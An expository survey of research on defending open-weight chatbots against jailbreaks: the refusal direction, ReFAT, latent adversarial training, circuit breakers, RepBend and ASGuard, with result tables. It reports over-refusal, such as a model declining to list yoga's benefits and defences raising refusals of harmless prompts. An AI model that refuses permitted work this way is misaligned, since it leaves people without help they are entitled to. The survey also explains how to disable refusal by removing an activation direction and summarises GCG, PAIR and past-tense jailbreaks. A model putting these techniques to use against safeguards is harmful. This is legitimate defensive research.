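Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a new perturbation at every update. If researchers knew which change in the activations makes a chatbot answer a harmful request, training could apply that change directly and skip the search. Researchers studying chatbots with publicly available weights have identified a single direction in the residual stream as a candidate. Other methods train the model, without any attack, until its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones.

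### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x).$$

$H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the residual stream at one layer and one token position after the instruction. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues used additional instructions to choose the candidate that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused refusals when added, with little other effect on the model.

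Removing a direction means subtracting the part of an activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h),$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Suppose a layer has two units, and the average activations are $(4,\,5)$ for harmful instructions and $(1,\,1)$ for harmless ones. Then $r = (3,\,4)$ and $\hat r = (0.6,\,0.8)$. The activation $(4,\,5)$ has a component of $2.4 + 4 = 6.4$ along $\hat r$, and removing it leaves $(0.16,\,-0.12)$.

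Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. When they removed the direction at every layer and position, the models answered many harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding $r$ at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction hardly affected general ability. The MMLU score of Llama 3 70B, for example, fell from 79.9% to 79.8%. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Refusal therefore seems largely separable from the rest of what these models do, so anyone who has the weights can easily disable it. Disabling it permanently in a model with 70 billion weights costs less than five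 dollars in computation.

The direction's meaning is less clear. The two groups of instructions differ in both harmfulness and whether the model refuses them, so Arditi and colleagues allow that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same difference of averages on newer models but groups the prompts by whether the model refused them.

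There may also be more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of chatbot safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. A model trained to withstand the loss of one direction could therefore still be vulnerable to an attack on another.

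### Training with the refusal direction removed

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) argue that most jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. They measured how GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks changed the average activations of harmful requests in three chatbots. Each attack moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had seen the same suppression, but only for one GCG-style suffix on one small model.

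Yu and colleagues then repeated the successful jailbreaks while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average for unattacked harmful requests. This stopped almost all of them. MT-Bench scores stayed within 0.2 points of the original under the same kind of intervention, so it probably doesn't make the models refuse ordinary requests.

Their training method, ReFAT, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even without the direction. It minimises the average of

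$$-\,p\,\log P(c\mid x,\,h-r)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log P(c\mid x,\,h)\;-\;\log P(v\mid u),$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $c$ a refusal, and $u$ and $v$ an ordinary request and a helpful answer. With $p = 0.5$, the model practises refusing with the direction removed half of the time. Training goes as follows:

1. Every four updates, compute $r$ at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. On about half of the updates, subtract $r$ from the activations of the harmful requests, for example in the last three quarters of the layers.
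3. Update the weights to make the refusals and the helpful answers more likely.

In the two-unit example, subtracting $r$ moves the average harmful activation from $(4,\,5)$ to $(1,\,1)$, the harmless average. The model then has to recognise the request as harmful from the other information in its activations. The paper's text describes this step as setting the component along the direction to zero, but its formula and pseudocode subtract all of $r$. The subtraction is applied only during training.

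ReFAT is adversarial training only in a loose sense. Training keeps recomputing $r$, so the perturbation changes with the network, but it doesn't search for the most damaging perturbation. Yu and colleagues compared the direction with 99 random perturbations of the same length and found that, when computed from the last few layers, it was close to the most harmful. This is a weak test because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually has almost nothing to do with refusal. A gradient-based search would have been a more demanding comparison.

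The table shows their main results. "Refusal training" uses the same data as ReFAT but doesn't remove the refusal direction. CAT is continuous adversarial training on embeddings, and the LAT model is the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The last four columns show attack success rates. In the final column, the attacker removes the refusal direction.

| Model | Training | MT-Bench | XSTest answered | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Direction removed |
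|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 7.24 | 97.2% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 6.85 | 96.4% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | R2D2 | 6.66 | 90.2% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.94 | 96.6% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 6.54 | 98.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 6.98 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
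| Mistral 7B | Original | 7.02 | 92.4% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training | 6.70 | 88.4% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 70.0% |
| Mistral 7B | R2D2 | 6.97 | 80.0% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 44.6% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 6.85 | 83.6% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 6.94 | 88.4% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | Original | 6.60 | 89.2% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 92.8% |
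| Gemma 7B | Refusal training | 6.46 | 88.4% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 7B | CAT | 6.50 | 87.9% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 7B | ReFAT | 6.53 | 88.7% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 18.8% |

The comparison with refusal training isolates the effect of removing the direction. Removing it more than halved GCG's success rate on all three models, and cut PAIR's by about half on Mistral and by more on the other two. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, however, refusal training alone accounted for most of the gain against GCG on Llama 3. It is hard to tell why the results differ, because the two sets of experiments used different data and graders.

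ReFAT's advantage over the other adversarial methods is most consistent against PAIR, the attack that rewords requests. Against GCG, it did slightly worse than CAT and LAT on Llama 3. Its lead in the last column means less, because that test closely resembles the perturbation used in training. ReFAT also did worse than refusal training when there was no attack. Llama 3 answered 7.6% of harmful requests after ReFAT and 4.9% after refusal training, compared with 10.4% before either.

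Clean performance changed little. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.26 points or less and MMLU scores by 0.7 points or less. In chat format, the three ReFAT models refused at most six of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the CAT models refused up to 15. The XSTest results may be too favourable, since the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts.

ReFAT needs an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, including the extra forward passes used to compute the direction. CAT and LAT each need 11 of each, and R2D2 needs 2,566 forward and six backward passes. The paper reports a 1,700-fold advantage for ReFAT over R2D2, but this holds only for forward passes, and the advantage is about 1,000-fold when backward passes are included.

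Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT by testing several values of $p$ and several sets of layers, but kept the published settings for CAT and R2D2. They report that small changes to those settings often reduced performance severely. They acknowledge that a more careful search could improve the results of every method.

Some GCG prompts still worked against ReFAT. They often led the model to answer in Italian or in very colloquial English, both far from the plain English instructions used to compute the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied text. This could help if the direction differs between languages and styles. But if several directions can control refusal within the same language, ReFAT would need to remove more than one.

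### How latent adversarial training changes refusal

LAT could affect how a model represents refusal, even though it does not target the refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions and so make it harder to remove. They compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with one trained on embedding attacks and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4, the layer Casper and colleagues had used. For each model, they computed a refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, removed it, and counted refusals on 520 test requests.

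With its own direction removed, the model trained on embedding attacks still refused 38.1% of the requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% for the LAT model. The confidence intervals for the original and the LAT model overlap, so LAT may not have made refusal easier to remove, but it clearly did not make it harder.

To see how each model represents refusal, Abbas and colleagues took the difference in activations between the two instructions in each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the direction that accounts for the most variation in these differences, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the next most, and so on.

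| Model | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% |

Abbas and colleagues call the LAT model's encoding concentrated, the opposite of what they had expected, because its first direction accounts for more of the variation and its first two directions together describe the differences far better than before. One could also call the encoding more distributed, because its second direction matters much more than in the other models.

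The direction computed from the LAT model was also the most effective one against all three models. The 38.1% for embedding attacks therefore seems too high, since an attacker could use the LAT model's direction instead. When all three models faced the same direction, the LAT model resisted it somewhat better than the others, although Abbas and colleagues do not consider this improvement definitive. The improvement would matter little against an attacker who has the weights, because they can compute the direction from the model they are attacking.

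The study covers only untargeted LAT on one model. Yu and colleagues tested a targeted LAT model, and its refusals were not much harder to disable. The attack succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% on the original model. LAT can make a chatbot more robust to jailbreak prompts and still leave its refusals easy to remove by changing its internal representations.

### Representation rerouting

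In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) use training to disrupt a model's representations of harmful content rather than to protect refusal. They argue that a model needs these representations to write harmful content, whichever jailbreak got past the refusal, so disrupting them should also work against unforeseen attacks.

Zou and colleagues call the method representation rerouting and compare its effect to an electrical circuit breaker. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights, in every linear layer up to layer 20. The "circuit" is a figure of speech, since the method does not identify heads or neurons that produce harmful answers, unlike methods that work on real circuits.

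Training compares the new model's activations with those of the original. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero:

$$L_s = \max\!\left(0,\;\frac{h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{orig}}}{\|h_{\text{new}}\|\,\|h_{\text{orig}}\|}\right).$$

On retain data, it is the distance between them:

$$L_r = \|h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{orig}}\|_2 .$$

Suppose the original activation on a harmful text is $(3,\,4)$. If the new one is $(4,\,3)$, the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$, so the loss is high. At $(4,\,-3)$ the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. Turning the activation further, to $(-3,\,-4)$, does not lower the loss any more. This limit has the same purpose as the cut-offs in continuous adversarial training. But the cosine does not restrict an activation's length, and Zou and colleagues found that the lengths often increased dramatically.

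The weights of the two losses change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r .$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The weight on harmful text therefore fell from about 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on retain data rose from about 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training first disrupts the harmful representations, then puts increasing emphasis on preserving the others. It uses no inner attack, and a run takes 20 minutes on one GPU.

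A model like Llama 3 normally refuses harmful requests, so the requests alone may not activate the representations that training should disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers without the requests that led to them, which reduced the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to Llama 3's retain data. Without the refusals, the success rate was lower, at 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

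Their main results are below. In the last two attacks, the attacker changes the embeddings or the hidden activations directly. TAP-Transfer reuses jailbreak prompts written by a language model, and the multilingual attack translates the requests into six languages.

| Test | Mistral 7B: original | Mistral 7B: R2D2 | Mistral 7B: rerouting | Llama 3 8B: original | Llama 3 8B: rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
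| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 65.4% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
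| Multilingual | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Hidden activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Rerouting was much more robust than R2D2 on average, although R2D2 did better against translated requests and against GCG, the attack it trains on. The difference suggests that training on one kind of attack protects less well against others. Rerouting was least effective against PAIR on Mistral, where almost a quarter of the requests still succeeded.

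The comparison of clean performance is less reliable. R2D2 belongs to the Zephyr family and had only supervised fine-tuning, while the rerouted model started from a different Mistral chatbot. R2D2's MT-Bench score of 6.00 therefore does not show how much adversarial training would have lowered the original Mistral model's score of 7.60. Most of the difference on the six benchmarks comes from TruthfulQA, where R2D2 scored 45.5% and the original Mistral 66.8%. On MMLU, R2D2 scored higher than the original.

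Comparing each rerouted model with its own original avoids this problem and shows almost no loss on these benchmarks. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama 3's from 2.2% to 6.2%. R2D2 refused 10.6% of them.

Zou and colleagues also applied rerouting to a chatbot that accepts images. PGD attacks on the images, with a budget of 32/255, succeeded for 91.0% of harmful prompts before training and 14.3% afterwards, while scores on two tests of ordinary performance barely changed. This is compatible with the trade-off in image classifiers, because a classifier has to label every attacked image correctly, whereas the chatbot only has to avoid harmful text, even if it produces nonsense instead. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not stop an attacker who only wants to cause a wrong label.

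An alternative is to monitor the activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise harmful activations and stop the answer. Across five attack settings, the better classifier reduced the average attack success rate against Mistral from 80.6% to 14.3%. Rerouting reduced it to 11.2%, with about the same rate of over-refusal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from harmful activations being easy to recognise. But the attacks did not target the classifier, and an attacker who knew about it might avoid detection.

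### Retests of circuit breakers

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate of embedding attacks on the released circuit breaker models to 100%, from 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3. The success rate was also 100% on three ordinary models in the same evaluation, so the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. They consider the threat relevant mainly to open-weight models, since users of a proprietary chatbot cannot change its embeddings.

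The retest covers only embedding attacks, but Schwinn and Geisler report that other evaluators, in unfinished work, were finding circuit breakers vulnerable to jailbreaks written by people. The published success rates for text attacks may therefore be too low as well. The retest also weakens the broader claim of Zou and colleagues that rerouting removes a model's ability to produce harmful output, because the released models still had that ability. Sheshadri and colleagues' retraining tests led to a similar conclusion about unlearning.

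A second retest, in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025), measured the released models' clean performance on eight benchmarks of general ability. The average fell from 59.2 to 58.9 for Mistral and from 67.1 to 66.5 for Llama 3, which confirms that rerouting lowers general ability only slightly on these benchmarks.

Over-refusal increased on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, which look like jailbreaks. The share answered fell from 92.0% to 52.4% for Llama 3 and from 100% to 82.0% for Mistral. But on XSTest, both released models answered slightly more prompts than the original models did.

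The retain data probably explain much of this contrast. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in theirs, so training directly preserved the models' behaviour on such prompts. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are closer in style to attacks, and the retain data may have contained nothing similar. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit breakers on data that included WildJailbreak, Llama 3 answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts. The large drop in answered prompts is therefore avoidable with the cosine loss, but the low over-refusal in the original evaluation did not carry over to a different kind of harmless prompt.

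### Representation Bending

Yousefpour and colleagues' own method, Representation Bending (RepBend), also moves the activations on harmful text away from the original ones. Its loss has four terms:

$$\tfrac12\|v_s\|_2\;-\;\alpha\|v_u\|_2\;-\;\beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the differences between the new and original activations on safe and unsafe text. Safe text includes refusals of harmful requests. The first term keeps activations on safe text close to the originals, and the second moves activations on unsafe text away from them. The third term raises $\overline{\cos}(A_u)$, the average cosine between the new model's activations on different harmful requests. This makes those activations more alike and encourages a consistent refusal. The last term, a KL divergence, keeps the new model's output on safe prompts close to the original's.

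Rerouting does not reward moving an activation further once it is at right angles to the original, whereas RepBend rewards any additional distance. If the original activation is $(3,\,4)$, then $(4,\,-3)$ and $(8,\,-6)$ both have a cosine loss of zero. Their distances from the original are about 7.1 and 11.2, so RepBend rewards the second more. Its second term has no lower limit, so the other terms and the fixed number of training steps have to limit how far the activation moves.

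The table compares RepBend with the released circuit breakers and with the ones that Yousefpour and colleagues trained themselves. The attack success rate is an average over eight tests, and general ability is an average over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Attack success | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 60.6% | 85.8% | 100% | 59.2 |
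| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers, released | 11.7% | 86.2% | 82.0% | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Circuit breakers, retrained | 19.2% | 86.9% | 97.6% | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | RepBend | 3.2% | 84.9% | 93.6% | 57.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 34.0% | 85.1% | 92.0% | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers, released | 8.0% | 85.8% | 52.4% | 66.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers, retrained | 8.6% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 66.6 |
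| Llama 3 8B | RepBend | 3.1% | 84.1% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

RepBend had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but it lowered general ability by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Its training data came partly from WildJailbreak, which puts the released circuit breakers at a disadvantage on that collection, so the retrained circuit breakers are the fairer comparison.

On Llama 3, nearly all of RepBend's advantage over the retrained circuit breakers comes from one of the eight tests, the embedding attack, which succeeded in 3.3% of cases against RepBend and 41.7% against the circuit breakers. The average success rates on the other seven tests are 3.1% and 3.8%. Schwinn and Geisler greatly raised the success rate of embedding attacks against circuit breakers, so a low rate on this test is weak evidence of robustness. On Mistral, RepBend keeps its advantage when this test is excluded, with an average of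 3.4% compared with 14.2% for the retrained circuit breakers.

The effect on harmless requests also varies between models. Yousefpour and colleagues applied RepBend to two more chatbots, adjusting only the learning rate and the number of steps. Qwen2.5 14B still answered 99.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 100%, and the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded fell from 17.2% to 7.5%. On the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded fell from 11.6% to 6.6%, but the share of harmless prompts answered dropped from 98.8% to 82.8% on WildJailbreak and from 78.7% to 70.3% on XSTest. Gemma's MMLU and MT-Bench scores rose slightly, so testing on those two benchmarks alone would not have revealed the loss.

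## Training or suppressing selected heads, neurons and circuits

Representation rerouting changes a model's activations on harmful text without identifying the heads or neurons that produce harmful answers. Other methods first look for those components, so that developers can retrain the model around them, switch them off, or use the search results to reduce the compute that adversarial training needs. Developers hope that changing only a few components will leave the rest of the model, and therefore its clean performance, intact.

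### Finding the components

The most direct way to test a component's role is ablation, which means setting its output to zero and measuring how the loss changes. If the loss rises on ordinary inputs, the component is necessary for normal performance, and if the loss falls on attacked inputs, the component was contributing to the attack.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its value from another run instead of with zero. Suppose a model refuses a request but answers a reworded version. A researcher runs both versions and copies one head's output from the run with the original wording into the run with the new wording. If the model now refuses, that head's response to the new wording helped the jailbreak succeed.

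Both tests need a separate run for every component. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) studies GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Even this small model has 144 attention heads, 12 blocks of neurons (MLP blocks) and 32,491 connections in its computational graph. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate many effects at once. The simplest score multiplies an activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which approximates how much the loss would change if the activation were zero.

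Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is more accurate. It scores the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\bigg|_{z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the activations in the two runs. The sum averages the gradient over $m$ points on the line between them. To see why this helps, suppose that the loss rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 in one run and 0 in the other. The gradient at 3 is zero, so a score based on that point alone would be zero, although swapping the activations changes the loss by 1. Over the whole line the gradient averages one third, and $3 \times \tfrac13$ gives the correct answer.

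Even a real ablation can mislead, because other components may take over the work of the missing one.

### Retraining around vulnerable heads

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, try to repair one specific weakness. Many chatbots refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail but answer when the user asks how people made them in the past. The repair has four steps:

1. Reword 100 harmful requests 20 times each. Collect cases in which the model refuses the present-tense version but answers the past-tense one, and cases in which it refuses both.
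2. Use EAP-IG to find the circuit for each group of cases, and select the heads that appear only when the jailbreak succeeds.
3. Freeze the model's weights and train a scaling vector for each selected head, so that the model refuses the jailbreaks.
4. Keep the scaling vectors fixed, fine-tune the model's weights on refusals, and then remove the vectors.

A scaling vector multiplies each number in a head's output by a separate factor. If the output is $(2,\,-1,\,4)$ and the vector is $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$, the result is $(2,\,-0.5,\,0)$. The search selected 11 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and between 7 and 10 in each of three other chatbots. Setting these heads to zero lowered the jailbreak's success rate by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads.

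ASGuard has no inner attack. Its scaling vectors make refusing easier during fine-tuning, whereas latent adversarial training (LAT) makes it harder. Park and colleagues argue that the model then learns to refuse without depending on the vulnerable heads.

The table compares ASGuard with ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of normal conversations and past-tense jailbreaks answered with refusals. "Over-refusal" is the share of difficult but harmless prompts that the model refused.

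| Model | Training | Past-tense attack success | Toxic prompts refused | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 42% | 88.5% | 28.9% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% | 94.1% | 50.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scaling only | 13% | 96.9% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASGuard | 8% | 96.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
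| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 51% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 47% | 91.1% | 38.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Scaling only | 37% | 94.3% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASGuard | 8% | 98.0% | 70.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 38% | 96.7% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 0% | 99.3% | 89.0% | 43.1% |
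| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 0% | 98.7% | 94.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Scaling only | 26% | 91.9% | 72.4% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ASGuard | 19% | 99.0% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Original | 28% | 92.5% | 43.5% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% | 94.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 8% | 99.6% | 91.8% | 58.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Scaling only | 17% | 92.8% | 48.8% | 59.5% |
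| OLMo 2 7B | ASGuard | 9% | 97.5% | 69.2% | 60.6% |

ASGuard made past-tense requests much less successful and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. But over-refusal rose by 17.5 points on Gemma, 57.6 on Qwen and amounts in between on the other two models, although Park and colleagues say that ASGuard minimises it. Their overall score obscures this increase because over-refusal makes up only a sixth of the score. Qwen fine-tuned with 30% refusals refused nearly every harmless prompt in the test but still scored 58.7 overall, compared with 58.8 for ASGuard.

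Comparing over-refusal at the same attack success rate is more informative. On Llama, linear interpolation between the two fine-tuning results gives about 72% over-refusal at an attack success rate of 8%, compared with 66.8% for ASGuard. By the same rough estimate, ASGuard's over-refusal is about 18 points lower on Qwen and 20 points lower on OLMo. On Gemma, fine-tuning with 5% refusals stopped the jailbreak completely at about the same level of over-refusal as ASGuard, but the model's MMLU score collapsed. ASGuard therefore probably improves the trade-off, but it reduces clean performance in ways that MMLU scores do not reflect.

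In a control experiment on Llama, Park and colleagues ran the whole procedure on ten random heads from outside the circuits. The attack success rate fell to 5%, lower than with the selected heads, but over-refusal reached 89.0%. Selecting the heads therefore seems to limit over-refusal more than it helps against the jailbreak.

The training and test requests both come from JailbreakBench, and Park and colleagues describe no split between them, so the past-tense figures may be too favourable. Training Llama on past-tense requests also reduced GCG's success rate from 15% to 1%. But a model that refuses two thirds of difficult harmless prompts will probably resist many attacks for that reason alone.

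When Park and colleagues searched for the jailbreak circuit again after training, ten of Llama's 11 heads no longer appeared in it. A simple classifier could still identify the tense of a request from some of these heads, so the model had apparently changed how it used the information without losing it. They also report that training sharpened this information, citing a rise in the classifier's accuracy on one head from 71.88% to 73.44%. These percentages equal 46 and 47 out of 64, so the difference may be a single prompt.

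In image classifiers, selective retraining can instead aim to recover clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues (not the FreeLB group) introduced robust critical fine-tuning in 2023. The method takes an adversarially trained network, finds the modules that matter little for robustness, and retrains them on clean images. It relies on some modules contributing less to robustness than others. If they all contributed equally, retraining any of them without attacks would risk losing some robustness. Because the retraining includes no attacks, developers have to test the finished network against strong attacks again.

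### Switching off heads in toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, switch off vulnerable heads when the classifier runs, without retraining it, so their method is not adversarial training. They fine-tuned two small transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise toxic text in Jigsaw, a data set of comments by people, and ToxiGen, a data set of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

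Their attack perturbs the embeddings with projected gradient descent (PGD) and then replaces the result with the nearest valid tokens. The change can be as small as replacing "Your observations" with "your terms" in an insult. They set each of a classifier's 144 heads to zero in turn, which they call activation patching, and then switched off the two heads whose removal most reduced the loss on attacked texts.

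The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy on attacked texts. The single-step method is adversarial training with one gradient step on the embeddings. The last column gives results for classifiers trained on a mix of clean and attacked texts.

| Classifier and data | Original | Two heads off | Single-step training | Attacked texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.88% / 0.00% | 94.71% / 66.00% | 94.96% / 42.74% | 88.74% / 65.81% |
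| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.45% / 0.00% | 93.89% / 73.14% | 94.89% / 69.01% | 83.56% / 59.09% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.33% / 0.20% | 81.36% / 29.10% | 83.16% / 34.96% | 82.87% / 45.31% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.24% / 0.00% | 85.52% / 29.78% | 86.90% / 38.67% | 86.48% / 58.89% |

On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, switching off two heads lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points for BERT and 19.5 for RoBERTa. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that these heads detect toxicity. On Jigsaw, switching them off appears to beat both kinds of training with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments are toxic, so a classifier that always answered "not toxic" would have 92.1% clean accuracy.

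Their results for other mixtures of toxic and harmless comments make it possible to estimate accuracy on each group separately. Without the two heads, RoBERTa missed about 41 more of every 100 unattacked toxic comments. Under attack, the same model correctly classified roughly 97% of harmless comments but almost none of the toxic ones. The pattern for BERT on Jigsaw was similar. Switching off the heads thus mostly undid attacks that made harmless comments look toxic, but someone disguising an abusive comment would still get it past the filter.

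The accuracy on attacked texts was measured only on texts where the attack had already succeeded against the original classifiers, so it is not robust accuracy in the usual sense. This selection explains the original classifiers' near-zero scores. Against RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the attack succeeded on only 32.6% of all texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe no new attack on the classifiers with heads switched off, and an adaptive attack might work through other heads.

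Single-step training slightly raised clean accuracy in all four cases, as embedding attacks had for other small language models. But it was unstable on Jigsaw. The table uses the best of ten passes through the data, and in the pass after that, accuracy on attacked texts fell from 42.7% to 10.9% for BERT and from 69.0% to 12.4% for RoBERTa.

The benefit of switching off heads differed between demographic groups. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy on attacked texts rose by 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people and 57.5 points for those mentioning white people. It rose by 90 points for Hindus and 100 points for people with learning disabilities, but each of these groups had fewer than 30 attacked comments. On ToxiGen, the increase was about 41 to 43 points for statements about Native Americans, and the smallest was 9.8 points, for statements about Chinese people. Some of the differences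 on Jigsaw could come from groups having different shares of toxic comments, since the method helped mainly with harmless ones.

In a larger safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, switching off a single head raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts from 3.3% to 40.6%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure the effect on clean accuracy. The heads most involved in the attack were mainly in the first two layers, while those most important for clean texts were in layers 7 to 14. This separation is more promising than the result for Jigsaw, where the same head ranked first for both the attack and clean texts.

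### Cheaper latent attacks on a pruned model

Component scores can also speed up LAT itself. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight PGD steps take about two thirds of the computation in LAT. They run these steps on a smaller copy of the model, which keeps only the neurons that matter most for the loss. The score of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ is

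$$s_{l,j}=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\left|a_{t,j}^{(l)}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{t,j}^{(l)}}\right|,$$

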